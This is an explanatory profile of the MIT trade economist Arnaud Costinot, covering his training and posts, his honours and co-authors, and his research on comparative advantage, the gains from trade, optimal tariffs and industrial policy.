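# Arnaud Costinot: his career, his trade economics and his work on taxing new technology

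## Training, academic posts and honours

Arnaud Costinot (born 1978) is a French and American economist who works on the theory of international trade. He is Ford Professor of Economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he has taught since 2008. Most of his papers are about either how much richer trade makes a country or whether its government should tax that trade. With Iván Werning, an MIT colleague, he has also studied whether governments should tax robots, since cheap imports and new machines can push down wages in much the same way.

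### From Dunkirk to MIT

Costinot grew up in Dunkirk, France, and moved to Paris for preparatory classes at Louis-le-Grand, a selective school. Two years later he entered the École Polytechnique, one of France's elite colleges. He told MIT News in 2013 that he had meant to study physics or mathematics there. Then a French government official gave a seminar on how the French thought about the euro and German reunification, and Costinot decided he wanted to work on such questions. He majored in applied mathematics, with economics as a second subject.

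Costinot received the Polytechnique degree in 2000, according to the August edition of his curriculum vitae (Costinot, 2026). He earned a master's in 2001 from the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales (EHESS), a graduate school for the social sciences in Paris, and a doctorate from Princeton in 2005. Giovanni Maggi, Avinash Dixit and Gene Grossman, all theorists of trade and trade policy, advised his dissertation, *Three Essays on International Trade and Institutions*. "Institutions" here means the rules under which people trade. His first published article, from 2008, is also about such rules and compares ways of writing international agreements on product standards.

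He became an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, in 2005 and spent the last of his three years in that post on a research fellowship back at Princeton. MIT hired him in 2008, again as an assistant professor. He became an associate professor in 2012 and a full professor in 2015, served as Associate Head of the economics department from 2021 to 2024, and has held the Ford chair since 2024. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, on its page *Arnaud Costinot*, and MIT's office for corporate relations still list him as Professor and Associate Head, but the economics department's page has his current title.

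Dunkirk's shipyard closed in the 1980s after losing its business to South Korea, and its commercial port shrank as traffic went to Rotterdam and Antwerp. With that background, Costinot told MIT News, he was "perhaps more sensitive than others" to the question of who loses when trade patterns shift. He said that "losses from trade tend to be much more concentrated than gains". If Americans buy T-shirts from China, the country as a whole can gain because tens of millions of people each save a little on clothes, even though a few textile towns lose a large part of their income.

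Costinot came from a town whose shipyard had closed, and this led him to focus on the gains from trade rather than on the people who lose from it. He said he wanted to measure the gains as accurately as possible because their size determines whether the losses are worth bearing. If the gains are very small, he suggested, many people would not accept much upheaval to get them. The argument is reasonable, but it requires measuring the losses too, and by 2013 he had done more work on the gains. He had published a solo paper on jobs and protectionism in 2009 and a joint one on trade and inequality in 2010. Estimates of how trade affected people's earnings came later, in a joint paper of 2022 and in a working paper on Finland after its trade with the Soviet Union collapsed.

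### What a co-editor decides

Costinot was a co-editor of the *Journal of International Economics*, a specialist journal in his field, from 2017 to 2020, and of the *American Economic Review*, one of the most prestigious journals in economics, from 2022 to 2025. Co-editors decide which papers these journals publish.

The American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy* sets out how the journal handles submissions. The editor assigns each manuscript to one co-editor, who handles it to the end. The co-editor may reject it without consulting referees if it looks unlikely to meet the journal's standard or too narrow for its readers. Otherwise, the co-editor decides after referees report. Before inviting the first revision of a paper, the co-editor must consult a second co-editor but need not follow their advice. Esther Duflo, then the journal's editor, wrote in her report for the American Economic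 Association's *Agenda for the Annual Business Meeting* (2023) that the editor does not review the co-editor's decision. A footnote in each published paper names the co-editor who accepted it.

Most of a co-editor's job is rejecting papers. In 2022, Costinot's first year, the journal received 1,729 submissions, and its editors rejected 41% of them without review. Duflo estimated the maximum acceptance rate for recent years' submissions at between 5% and 7%. The rules limit a co-editor's influence on his own speciality by barring him from handling papers by anyone at his institution, or by anyone he is writing with or has published with in the past two years. Costinot therefore could not handle papers by several of the most active trade economists, because he writes with them.

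The *Journal of International Economics* gave Costinot its Best Coeditor Prize in 2020.

### Honours

Three of his awards came in 2010 and 2011, and all three are for people at the start of a career. The French economic association AFSE, in *Prix Edmond Malinvaud*, describes a prize for the best scientific article by a young economist. Nobody can apply for it; a jury picks the winner. AFSE created the prize in 2010 and Costinot was the first to receive it, for "An Elementary Theory of Comparative Advantage", which he had published the year before in *Econometrica*. (The next year's prize went to Emmanuel Farhi for a paper written with Iván Werning, who had yet to publish anything with Costinot.)

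Also in 2010, Costinot received a Sloan Research Fellowship, which the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gives to young scientists and scholars, often in their first faculty jobs, to help them set up independent research. MIT News counted five winners at MIT that year, and Costinot was the only economist. In 2011 he received the Excellence Award in Global Economic Affairs from the Kiel Institute, a German centre for research on the world economy. According to London Business School's *Top young researcher accolade for Surico*, a notice about another of that year's winners, candidates must be under 35 and submit up to three papers, and winners get a fellowship with money and administrative help for a research project.

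His two later honours are elections to learned societies. The Econometric Society, an international body for economic theory and its links to mathematics and statistics, made him one of its 51 new Fellows in 2021. Members nominate the candidates, who must have published original contributions to economic theory, or statistical or mathematical analysis with a definite bearing on it (New Economic School, 2021). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which draws its members from all scholarly fields and from public life, elected him to its social and behavioural sciences class in 2023.

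### Co-authors

Costinot lists 23 refereed publications. He wrote four of them alone, all published in 2008 and 2009. The later ones are all joint work, and readers can often predict the kind of paper from the second author's name.

| Co-author | Refereed papers together | Shared themes |
|---|---|---|
| Dave Donaldson | 9 | Testing trade theory on data, from crop yields to sales of medicines; industrial policy |
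| Iván Werning | 5 | When and how to tax trade, flows of capital, and new technology |
| Andrés Rodríguez-Clare | 4 | How large the gains from trade are; also short pieces on tariffs for the general public |
| Jonathan Vogel | 3 | Assignment models, which work out which workers, firms or countries end up doing which tasks; inequality |
| Rodrigo Adão | 3 | Predicting the effects of trade shocks and checking the predictions; who gains and loses earnings |

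Some papers belong in more than one row. Costinot wrote a 2015 paper on comparative advantage and trade policy with Donaldson, Vogel and Werning, and all three papers listed for Adão also include Donaldson. The themes overlap too, as when Rodríguez-Clare joined Costinot and Werning in 2020 for a paper on trade policy when firms differ in productivity. Still, Costinot tends to do measurement and testing with Donaldson, Rodríguez-Clare and Adão, and tax theory with Werning. John Becko, a newer collaborator, is a coauthor of three current working papers. Two of them, also with Adão and Donaldson, study the tariffs that governments actually set.

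### Comparative advantage, tariffs and corrective taxes

A country has a comparative advantage in the goods it can make at a lower cost, relative to other goods, than its trading partners can. David Ricardo's example from 1817 shows why relative cost matters. In England, a certain amount of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year, and a certain amount of wine takes 120. In Portugal, the same cloth takes 90 men and the same wine 80. Portugal can still gain by buying cloth from England, even though it needs less labour to make both goods.

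But the two countries give up different amounts of cloth to make a unit of wine. The 120 men who make it in England could have made 1.2 units of cloth, while the 80 who make it in Portugal could have made only about 0.89. Portugal therefore gives up less cloth to make wine, and England gives up less wine to make cloth. If England trades one unit of cloth for one unit of Portuguese wine, it makes the extra cloth with 100 men and gets wine that would have taken 120, so it saves the labour of 20. Portugal makes the extra wine with 80 men and gets cloth that would have taken 90, so it saves the labour of 10.

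Any price between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine leaves both countries better off. Each country's gain from trade is the rise in its real income compared with having no trade at all. The price within that range determines how the two countries share the gains. Economists call the price of a country's exports relative to its imports its terms of trade, and much of the argument over tariffs is about whether a country can shift them in its own favour.

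In Ricardo's example, English winemakers become clothmakers immediately and lose nothing. That simplification is fair for explaining why trade is beneficial, but it is a poor one for studying who loses from trade.

A tariff is a tax on imports that creates a gap between the price the buyer at home pays and the price the seller abroad receives. In *Seven questions about tariffs that everyone should know the answer to*, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2025) take the example of a 50% American tariff on a $20 doll from China. The US government collects $10 on each imported doll, so if the Chinese producer still receives $20, the American buyer pays $30. Someone who would have paid up to $25 now goes without and loses $5, the difference between what the doll was worth to her and its old price. An American firm that can make the doll for $25 can now profitably do so, which wastes another $5 because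 the country could have imported the same doll for $20. The $10 collected on each doll still imported is not wasted, because it goes from the buyer to the government.

All this assumes that the buyer and the seller bear the full consequences of their deal. If they don't, a tax may do some good. A Pigouvian tax, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an action does to others that the person acting ignores. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, a tax of $100 a ton leads a factory to emit a ton only when doing so is worth more than $100 to the factory.

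Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, apply the same logic to imports. Importing palm oil from Indonesia is not itself pollution, but it may lead to more of it, through deforestation. Their formula for the tariff on a good, when this is the only reason for having one and the government has no better tax to use, is

tariff = (social harm per unit of pollution) × (change in pollution per extra unit imported).

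If each ton of carbon dioxide still does $100 of damage and, for illustration, each extra ton of imported palm oil adds two tons of carbon dioxide to the world's emissions, the right tariff is $200 a ton of palm oil. At a tariff of $150, cutting imports by one ton loses the country $150, the gap between what the last buyer was willing to pay and what the foreign seller charged, but avoids $200 of harm. Further cuts are worthwhile until the two amounts are equal.

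The two numbers on the right of the formula are sufficient statistics, measurable quantities that carry all the information the formula needs, so economists don't have to model the rest of the economy. Cutting palm oil imports might change wages or the price of soya, or send the oil to China instead, and each of these would alter world emissions. The second number already includes all these effects, so none needs a separate term. This is a large part of the method's appeal to Costinot and Werning, who stress that the formula keeps the same form however complicated the economy is.

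The formula does not remove every complication. Somebody still has to find out how much world emissions change when one country imports less palm oil, and no government runs that experiment. Costinot and Werning point to studies that estimate the number by combining theory with data, so the estimate often depends on a model of the economy even though the formula does not. The numbers may also change as the tariff does. With figures measured today, the formula can show whether a tariff is too low or too high, but an economist would have to measure again as the tariff changes to know where to stop.

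## Comparative advantage and the size of the gains from trade

Costinot treats comparative advantage as a theory that economists can extend beyond Ricardo's two countries and two goods, check against data, and use to measure the gains from trade. In *Old Idea, New Insights*, Costinot and Donaldson (2017) take their questions from Ricardo's example: who trades what with whom, who gains, and how much. They also retell how the mathematician Stan Ulam challenged the economist Paul Samuelson to name one proposition in the social sciences that was both true and nontrivial. Samuelson eventually offered comparative advantage. In *Ricardo's Theory of Comparative Advantage*, Costinot and Donaldson (2012) pointed out that Samuelson meant the theory was mathematically correct, which is a separate question from whether countries actually behave as it predicts.

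### From two goods to many

With two countries and two goods, a single comparison of costs determines which country makes which good. Economists can usually say much less when there are dozens of countries and hundreds of goods, but Costinot (2009), in *An Elementary Theory of Comparative Advantage*, found a condition under which the simple answer still holds.

The condition is log-supermodularity, which roughly means that having more of one thing helps proportionally more when you also have more of another. Suppose we rank countries by the quality of their banks, and industries by how much outside finance they need. Productivity is log-supermodular if good banks raise it by a larger proportion in the industries that need more finance. Here is a made-up example, in units of output per worker:

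| | Shirts (need little finance) | Machines (need a lot) |
|---|---|---|
| Country with strong banks | 4 | 6 |
| Country with weak banks | 2 | 1 |

The country with strong banks is better at both, but it is six times as productive in machines and only twice as productive in shirts. The condition is that the first ratio is at least as large as the second:

6/1 ≥ 4/2.

The country with strong banks gives up two-thirds of a shirt to make one more machine, and the other country gives up two shirts. If a machine's world price is between two-thirds of a shirt and two shirts, the first country makes machines and the second makes shirts. If we change the 6 to 1.5, the country with strong banks is still better at making both goods, but the inequality fails and the countries swap industries.

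Costinot showed that if the inequality holds for every pair of countries and every pair of industries, a country with better banks never specialises in an industry that needs less finance than the industry of a country with worse banks. He also showed that the condition is necessary, because when it fails, this pattern does not hold in some economies.

The same mathematics applies to countries that differ in their workers rather than their technology. If one country has a larger share of educated workers, and educated workers have their largest proportional lead in complex industries, it produces relatively more in those industries. Economists had previously derived such results by assuming that skills or firms' productivity followed a particular statistical distribution. Costinot showed that many of those results needed only log-supermodularity.

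The theory is much weaker when countries differ in both technology and their supply of skilled workers, as real countries do. A technological edge in one industry can draw skilled workers out of another and change the order of the industries in the middle of the ranking. Costinot could then make firm predictions only about the two industries at the ends.

### Which workers do which tasks

Costinot and Vogel (2010), in *Matching and Inequality in the World Economy*, applied comparative advantage to wages. In their model of how workers are assigned to tasks, skilled workers may be better at every task, but their proportional lead is largest in the tasks where skill matters most.

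Employers compete for workers until each worker earns the full value of what she produces, so she ends up in the task where that value is highest. More skilled workers take more demanding tasks.

The sorting then determines pay. At each level of skill, the reward for having slightly more of it equals the extra output it brings in the task the worker is doing:

d ln w(s)/ds = ∂ ln A(s, M(s))/∂s,

where w(s) is the wage of a worker with skill s, M(s) is her task, and A is her productivity in it. Suppose an extra year of training makes people 4% more productive at bookkeeping and 9% more productive at financial analysis. While workers with roughly that much training do the bookkeeping, the extra year raises pay by 4%. If they all move up to financial analysis, it raises pay by 9%. So anything that moves workers into more demanding tasks widens the gaps between their wages, and anything that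 moves them into easier tasks narrows the gaps.

Trade can widen or narrow wage gaps. When a country with many skilled workers opens up to one with few, skilled workers make up a smaller share of the combined workforce than they did of the first country's. Workers in the first country therefore move into more demanding tasks, and the wage gap between any two workers with different skill levels widens. In the second country, workers move into less demanding tasks and the gaps narrow. Textbooks had long taught a version of this for two groups, skilled and unskilled, and Costinot and Vogel extended it to the whole pay scale.

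Suppose instead that the two countries have identical workforces, but the first uses technology that relies more on demanding tasks. Opening to trade now lowers the relative demand for its skilled workers, so inequality there falls. Costinot and Vogel cite Daron Acemoglu's argument that countries with many skilled workers also tend to use technology that favours them. The two effects would then work in opposite directions, which could explain why studies of trade and inequality find such inconsistent results. That may be right, but a theory that allows inequality to either rise or fall is hard to refute until somebody measures the differences in skills and technology separately.

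New technology affects wages through the same channel. If it raises demand for the most skill-intensive tasks everywhere, all workers move to more skill-intensive tasks and wage gaps widen in every country. If it raises demand for both the most and the least skill-intensive tasks, it draws workers out of the middle, so wage gaps narrow among the less skilled and widen among the more skilled. In the model, as in Ricardo's example, workers change jobs instantly and at no cost.

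### Testing Ricardo on farmland

Ricardo's theory is hard to test because countries don't make the goods they are bad at. If England produces no wine, nobody can observe how productive English winemakers would have been. Costinot and Donaldson avoided this problem by studying farming, because agronomists can estimate how well a crop would grow on land where nobody plants it.

Costinot and Donaldson used a model from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that predicts crop yields from soil, climate and water. It covers 17 crops on 1.6 million plots of land in 55 countries. From these yields and crop prices, they calculated how much of each crop each country would grow if Ricardo's theory were right, and compared that with what it actually grew.

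Published accounts differ widely on how well the prediction did. MIT News reported a figure of 0.212, with a margin of error of 0.057, where 1 would mean the world worked just as Ricardo supposed. If this is the slope of the relationship, a country with 10% more predicted output of a crop grows only about 2% more of it. But Costinot and Donaldson's abstract in MIT's library repository gives a slope of 0.84, with predicted output accounting for 93% of the variation in actual output. These can't be the same calculation. Both figures are positive, so the direction of Ricardo's prediction holds up either way, but the theory would be a good guide to how much each country grows if the slope is 0.84 and a weak one if it is 0.212. Costinot told MIT News that the theory "still has substantial explanatory power", which fits the higher figure much better.

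Pol Antràs, a trade economist at Harvard, called the paper ingenious but noted that know-how and equipment also affect what farmers grow, and that many other things drive trade. Costinot and Donaldson added that the agronomists' yield estimates might be wrong. Random errors would tend to flatten the measured relationship, so the true one could be stronger than 0.212.

In *Evolving Comparative Advantage and the Impact of Climate Change in Agricultural Markets*, Costinot, Donaldson and Smith (2016) then used the same kind of data to estimate the economic losses from a hotter climate. They start with two imaginary islands that each grow wheat and rice. Climate change ruins much of the wheat land on one island and much of the rice land on the other. If each island switches entirely to the crop that still grows well there and trades for the other crop, nobody eats any less. If the islands can't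 switch crops, or can't trade, people become poorer.

To find out how much this matters in practice, they took predicted yields for 10 crops on 1.7 million fields, before and after climate change, and put them into a model of world farming and trade. They ran it three times:

| What can adjust | Loss of world GDP |
|---|---|
| Farmers can switch crops and countries can change what they trade | 0.26% |
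| Countries can change what they trade, but farmers can't switch crops | 0.78% |
| Farmers can switch crops, but each country exports a fixed share of each crop | 0.27% |

The 10 crops make up only 1.8% of world GDP, so even the smallest of these losses is about 14% of the crops' value. Some countries, such as Malawi, do far worse than average. Switching crops prevents two-thirds of the damage, while changes in export patterns prevent almost none.

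The 0.27% in the last row shows that countries gain little from changing the share of each crop they export. It doesn't show that trade in food is unimportant, because countries still trade in that scenario. *Trade to adapt* (2025), a policy brief from LISER, a Luxembourg research institute, cites the 2016 study for the idea that climate change shifts comparative advantage, and suggests that trade "may be a powerful tool" for adapting. That could be true when workers can leave farming altogether, but the study's estimates for crops give it little support.

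The size of the loss depends heavily on the climate forecast. The 0.26% figure comes from one of 11 climate scenarios in the data, and Costinot and colleagues found large uncertainty about the total. In all their checks, switching crops still mattered much more than changing trade. They also assume that people spend a fixed amount of money on crops, however expensive food becomes.

### A formula for the gains from trade

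While these studies concern what countries produce, Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012) examined how much richer trade makes them. *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* showed that, given just two sufficient statistics, a large class of models gives the same answer. One is λ, the share of a country's spending that goes on domestic goods. The other is the trade elasticity, ε, which measures how strongly buyers turn away from imports when trade costs rise. If ε is −5, a 1% rise in trade costs cuts imports by about 5% relative to domestic purchases.

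In the simplest case, each country makes a single good that nobody else can make. When imports become cheaper, real income rises by the fall in each import's price, weighted by its share of spending. Economists often can't observe these prices directly, because they include the hidden costs of trading. They can observe buyers shifting their spending towards whatever has become cheaper, and with ε they can work back from that shift to the change in price. When they add this up over all suppliers, everything except λ cancels out:

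new real income / old real income = (new λ / old λ)^(1/ε).

Without trade, people would buy only domestic goods and λ would be 1. The gains from trade, as a share of current income, are therefore

1 − λ^(−1/ε).

In 2000, imports were about 7% of US spending, so λ was 0.93. With an elasticity of −5, the gains are 1 − 0.93^(1/5), or 1.4% of income. With an elasticity of −10, they are 0.7%, because buyers who switch easily between foreign and domestic goods must gain little from having the foreign ones.

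These numbers are small given how much economists care about the gains from trade. Costinot wanted to weigh the gains against the losses, but the formula can't measure the losses because it assumes one kind of labour and a single representative consumer. It leaves out the different types of workers in the 2010 model, some of whom lose when trade opens up.

Its other assumptions are strong too. Costs must rise in proportion to output, apart from fixed costs such as those of entering a foreign market. Trade must balance, and profits must be a constant share of revenue. Most importantly, ε must be the same for every foreign supplier and at every level of trade. Without trade there are no imports, so the formula applies an elasticity measured at today's level of trade all the way down to zero imports.

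Using a single average elasticity can also understate the gains from trade when some goods are hard to replace. Suppose Americans spend half their money on goods with an elasticity of −10 and half on goods with an elasticity of −1, and import 7% of each. The formula gives gains of 1.3% with the average elasticity, −5.5, but 3.9% if we apply it to each half separately and combine the results. Nearly all of the 3.9% comes from the goods that are hard to replace. Arkolakis and colleagues showed how to extend the formula to many industries and to imported inputs, but the extended version needs more data.

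Comparative advantage between industries, as in Ricardo's example, may account for surprisingly little of the gains from trade. Costinot, Donaldson and Komunjer (2010), in *What Goods Do Countries Trade?*, estimated that removing it would reduce the gains by 5.5% on average. If the gains are 1.4% of income, that reduction is less than 0.1% of income. In their model, most of the gains come from differences within industries.

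### Do differences between firms matter?

The 2012 paper was provocative because trade economists had spent a decade studying individual firms. In Marc Melitz's well-known 2003 model, trade lets the most productive firms expand into foreign markets and drives the least productive out of business. This raises average productivity, which looks like a gain that older models missed. Arkolakis and colleagues wrote that such work had so far added "not much" to estimates of the total gains.

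They accept that trade changes which firms survive, but argue that λ and ε already reflect these changes. If better firms start exporting when trade becomes cheaper, for instance, the measured trade elasticity reflects their exports. Studying firms shows where the gains come from, but adding a separate gain would count the same gain twice.

Melitz and Stephen Redding replied in *New Trade Models, New Welfare Implications* (2015). They objected to comparing models with λ and ε held equal, because both result from how an economy works. If two economies have the same tastes and trade costs, but firms differ in productivity in only one of them, that economy has an additional way to adjust to trade and gains more.

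I think both comparisons are legitimate, though they answer different questions.

Economists can use data on λ and ε in the 2012 formula to calculate what trade is worth to a country, if the formula's assumptions hold. To find out whether differences between firms make trade more valuable, they need Melitz and Redding's comparison.

Their second objection is more serious because it concerns the assumptions themselves. In models like Melitz's, ε is constant only if firms' productivity follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few firms are enormously productive and productivity has no upper limit. Even a small departure, such as putting a ceiling on productivity, makes ε vary between markets and with the cost of trade. Then λ and ε are no longer enough to calculate the gains from trade, and economists also need data on firms. Costinot had shown in 2009 that predictions about who makes what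 often don't depend on a Pareto distribution, but the prediction of how much they gain does.

A changing elasticity could make the gains 2.5% rather than 1.4%. This would happen if ε were −5 for the first half of the fall from today's US imports to none and −2 for the second half, and if the formula still held for each small step.

*The Elusive Pro-Competitive Effects of Trade* (2019), by Costinot, Arkolakis, Donaldson and Rodríguez-Clare, allows markups, the gap between price and cost, to vary. It finds that the gains from trade are at best equal to those with constant markups, and usually slightly smaller. Many economists expect larger gains because foreign competition should force domestic firms to cut their markups. One reason the paper finds otherwise is that foreign firms whose costs fall keep part of the saving by raising their own markups. The paper is a good answer to the claim that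 the 2012 formula misses large gains from competition, but a less complete answer to Melitz and Redding, because its main result still relies on a Pareto distribution.

### How much the United States gains

In 2018 Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare analysed the US gains from trade by treating imports as a way of hiring foreign labour and capital, and asking what Americans would pay to keep access to them. They discussed estimates from 2% to 8% of GDP, well above the 2012 figures. They repeated the range in 2025 but warned that it rests on strong assumptions. US imports are now about 15% of GDP, and buyers may behave very differently as that share approaches zero. Losing critical inputs such as rare earth minerals could cost far more than the models predict, at least until American firms developed substitutes.

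Economists cannot observe what would happen if all US trade ended, but they can test their models on smaller changes. Costinot, Adão and Donaldson published a method for this in 2025 and applied it to the US–China trade war that began in 2018. They started with a model by Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues, who had estimated the US loss at 0.04% of GDP after other countries retaliated. The method compares the changes that a model predicts with those that followed the tariffs. If the model is right about the tariffs' effects, its errors should be unrelated to how much tariffs rose.

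This is a much harder test than checking whether a model fits the data used to build it, but it can't settle the argument over the total gains. Comparing goods with and without higher tariffs reveals little about whether all US import prices moved together relative to export prices, and the national gain or loss depends on that. A model could also accurately predict the effects of a trade war that cost a fraction of a percent of GDP but be badly wrong about the effects of ending all trade.

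The most useful evidence would come from countries that went from almost no trade to a lot of it, or the reverse. Japan's opening in the nineteenth century, which Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown studied in 2004, is one of the few clear cases. If the trade elasticity were about the same at very low and very high levels of trade, the 2012 formula would be a good approximation and Melitz and Redding's objection would matter little in practice. If buyers became much less willing to switch as imports shrank, the formula would understate the gains, perhaps by a lot. Data on firms could also help by showing whether the elasticity varies between markets as Melitz and Redding's model predicts.

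## When a country should tax trade: the work with Iván Werning

With Iván Werning, Costinot has spent more than a decade working out when a country gains by taxing its trade, and how high the tax should be. They would set each tariff equal to the harm that importers do to others and ignore. That harm may be large or zero, and if imports do some good that importers ignore, Costinot and Werning would subsidize those imports. Two older schools of thought give different answers. Mercantilists, who believe that exports make a country rich and imports make it poor, would use tariffs to shrink a trade deficit (the amount by which imports exceed exports), while classical free traders would have no tariffs.

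### Trade as a technology

In their 2026 article, Costinot and Werning imagine a government that bans all consumption. The country stops importing and exports what it makes, so its deficit becomes a surplus, but it is no better off. Exports are what a country gives up to get imports. A surplus is a form of saving rather than a profit, and it can be sensible because it buys foreign assets that will pay for imports later.

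Costinot and Werning take the case for free trade much more seriously. The trade economist Elhanan Helpman told them that when he taught a course on trade policy in the 1970s, Milton Friedman asked him what there was to teach, since free trade was obviously best. They explain the reasoning by treating trade as a technology. A country can get an electric car by building one, or by making something else and exchanging it for a car. Opening to trade is like inventing a cheaper way to make cars. An extra method can't make a country poorer if people always use the best one available.

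But people don't always use a technology well, because some of the harm may fall on others. Governments regulate polluting factories for this reason, and Costinot and Werning treat imports the same way, as in their palm oil example. Imports can also do harm by drawing workers out of industries where firms charge high markups over their costs, and so produce and employ too little. A tariff may help in that case. If imports mostly compete with low-markup industries instead, they push workers towards the high-markup ones, and the government should subsidise the imports. When a country has several reasons to tax a good, it adds up the taxes that each reason would justify.

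### Making foreigners pay

A large country can also use a tariff to push down the price it pays foreigners. Suppose Americans import 100 million dolls at $20 each, and cutting imports by 10% would lower the foreign price by 2%. At that rate, buying 1 million fewer dolls lowers the price by 4 cents. Americans save 4 cents on each of the other 99 million, or about $4 million in all, which is $4 for every doll they give up. No buyer takes this into account, because nearly all of the saving from her decision goes to other people. The tariff should therefore be $4, or 20% of the foreign price:

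tariff rate = (% fall in foreign price) / (% fall in imports) = 2/10 = 20%.

This is the terms-of-trade tariff, which is zero if the country is too small to affect foreign prices. Cutting doll imports may also change the prices of other goods, so the full formula adds up the savings on all the country's imports and the extra earnings on all its exports.

The tariff makes Americans richer by making foreigners poorer, and foreigners lose more than Americans gain. The 20% figure leaves out the foreigners' loss. If Americans valued a dollar in foreign hands half as much as one of their own, the tariff in this example would be 10%, and if they valued the two equally it would be zero. Francis Edgeworth, who helped develop the theory, wanted to label it "POISON" because he expected governments to abuse it.

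Estimates of these tariffs can be very large. Costinot and Werning cite a median of about 60% from work by Ralph Ossa and about 160% from a simpler analysis by Christian Broda and colleagues. A 160% tariff would be right only if a 10% cut in imports lowered the foreign price by 16%. Both estimates leave out retaliation, and both rely on a model for the response of foreign prices instead of observations of what happened when a country changed its tariffs.

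### From capital controls to small exporters

The same motive applies to borrowing. A country that borrows gets goods today and gives up goods later, so the interest rate is part of the price of its imports. In *A Theory of Capital Controls as Dynamic Terms-of-Trade Manipulation*, Costinot, Lorenzoni and Werning (2014) modelled two countries with output fixed in advance, one of which taxes international capital flows for its own benefit while the other does not respond. They proved that a country growing faster than the rest of the world has an incentive to encourage saving, by taxing capital inflows or subsidising outflows. Such a country wants to borrow against its future income, and borrowing less lowers the interest rate on what it still borrows.

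In their survey *Capital Controls*, Rebucci and Ma find a stronger case for these controls in the damage that borrowers do to others by making financial crises and recessions worse.

A year later, Costinot and Werning turned to trade in goods in *Comparative Advantage and Optimal Trade Policy* (2015), written with Dave Donaldson and Jonathan Vogel. They used Ricardo's model with two countries, many goods, and labour as the only input. Again, only one country sets taxes. They proved that it should tax all imports at the same rate, which can be zero, and that its export taxes should be at least as high on goods in which its comparative advantage is stronger as on those in which it is weaker.

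Suppose a country can make a pump for $60 and foreigners can make it for $100. Competition between the country's own firms drives the price down to $60, but the government can add an export tax of almost $40 before foreigners start making their own pumps. If the country can make a drill for $90 and foreigners can make it for $100, the government can add only $10. For the goods in which the country's advantage is greatest, the tax stops rising once a higher price would lose too many sales.

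In a simulation with the United States and the rest of the world, these taxes raised the US gains from trade by 20% when all goods were agricultural and by 33% when all were manufactured. The best uniform tariff raised them by only 9% in either case. Differences between goods matter a lot for setting taxes, although the 2012 formula for the total gains from trade largely leaves them out. Still, if the gains from trade are 1.4% of US income, raising them by a third adds a modest amount, less than 0.5% of income, even if no other country retaliates.

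The country could get the same result with a uniform import tariff and export subsidies that are smaller where its comparative advantage is stronger. This follows from Lerner symmetry, Abba Lerner's 1936 result that a uniform tax on imports has the same effects as a uniform tax on exports. Suppose a farmer sells $100 of wheat abroad and spends the money on foreign toys. With a 25% import tariff, she gets $80 of toys and pays $20 in tax. With a 20% export tax, she pays $20 in tax when she sells the wheat and spends the remaining $80 on toys.

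Lerner had only two countries and two goods. Costinot and Werning (2019), in *Lerner Symmetry*, proved the result for any number of countries, goods and firms, and found that trade doesn't have to balance. Under perfect competition they need three conditions:

- A firm's choices in one country don't affect what it can produce in another.
- People don't work or take holidays abroad.
- Foreigners own no assets in the country that changes its taxes. Otherwise the change shifts wealth between countries.

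When firms have market power, the proof effectively assumes there are no multinational firms. Costinot and Werning point out that counterexamples exist if any of the three conditions fails, and all three fail to some extent in a modern economy. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Trade Tariffs*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), finds significant short-term departures from Lerner symmetry when exchange rates adjust slowly. The theorem is still useful for judging what counts as protectionism. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare use it to explain why the European Union's value-added tax doesn't favour European firms, even though it applies to American goods sold in Europe and not to European goods sold in America.

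In *Micro to Macro*, Costinot, Rodríguez-Clare and Werning (2020) asked whether a country should tax large and small firms differently. They started from a model like Melitz's, in which each firm sells its own variety of a good and may face a fixed cost of exporting, and let the government set a separate tax for every firm. They proved that the government should subsidise imports from the least profitable foreign exporters, but tax or subsidise all domestic exporters at the same rate.

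The subsidy is meant to encourage buying from these firms, because buying more from them can lower prices. A small foreign firm won't export until it can sell enough to cover its fixed cost. If Americans buy a little more, the firm enters the market, and they can get a product that was previously unavailable at any price. Individual buyers don't take this effect into account.

The pattern also holds in a trade war in which both countries set their taxes strategically. By March 2016, 133 regional trade agreements had provisions on small and medium-sized firms. Costinot and colleagues suggest that a good agreement might restrict these firms' exports instead of promoting them, because each country subsidises them at the other's expense. No customs office could tax every foreign firm according to its profits, but Costinot and colleagues also show that if a government has to charge all foreign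 firms the same tariff, the best tariff is lower when firms choose whether to export.

### When a tariff is the wrong tool

Even if imports do harm, another policy may deal with the harm better than a tariff. Under the targeting principle, governments should use the policy that acts on a problem most directly. Costinot and Werning compare using tariffs for domestic problems to "acupuncture with a fork".

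Suppose imported computer chips cost $100, and each chip made at home gives other domestic firms $20 worth of know-how. With a $20 tariff, domestic firms make every chip they can produce for up to $120, which is the efficient amount. But the tariff also raises the price of chips to $120, so a buyer who values one at $110 goes without. A subsidy of $20 per chip leads to the same production and leaves the price at $100. Because the subsidy pays chipmakers for the benefit to other firms, the formula then gives a tariff of zero.

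Bartelme, Costinot and colleagues (2024) examined how much a country could gain from such subsidies. Their paper, *The Textbook Case for Industrial Policy*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, studies industries where every firm becomes more productive as the whole industry grows. Using 2010 data for 61 countries, they checked whether industries that are large because of strong demand at home also export more, and inferred from this how much size lowers costs. On average, 10% more workers in a manufacturing industry made it about 2% more productive.

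They then assumed a government that knows all of this, cares only about its people's welfare, and can use trade taxes to protect its terms of trade. The best subsidies raised welfare by the equivalent of just 1.08% of GDP on average, and by between 0.59% and 2.06% across countries. The gain from expanding one industry is roughly

½ × (effect of size on productivity) × (growth of the industry) × (its share of GDP).

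With an effect of 0.21, an industry that makes up 10% of GDP and grows by 20% adds only about 0.2% of GDP. If all workers could move into the manufacturing industry with the largest economies of scale, the same calculation would give 12.4%. But few workers move, because buyers at home and abroad don't want much more of what the favoured industries make.

The average gain rises to 4.06% when industries also buy inputs from each other. In the published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How strong is the best case for industrial policy?* (2025), they compare this with South Korea, where GDP per person grew by 6.82% a year from 1960 to 1989. The one-off gain is therefore smaller than an average year of Korean growth in that period. This is good evidence against expecting miracles from economies of scale alone, but weaker evidence on other arguments for industrial policy, such as helping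 firms that can't borrow, which the model leaves out.

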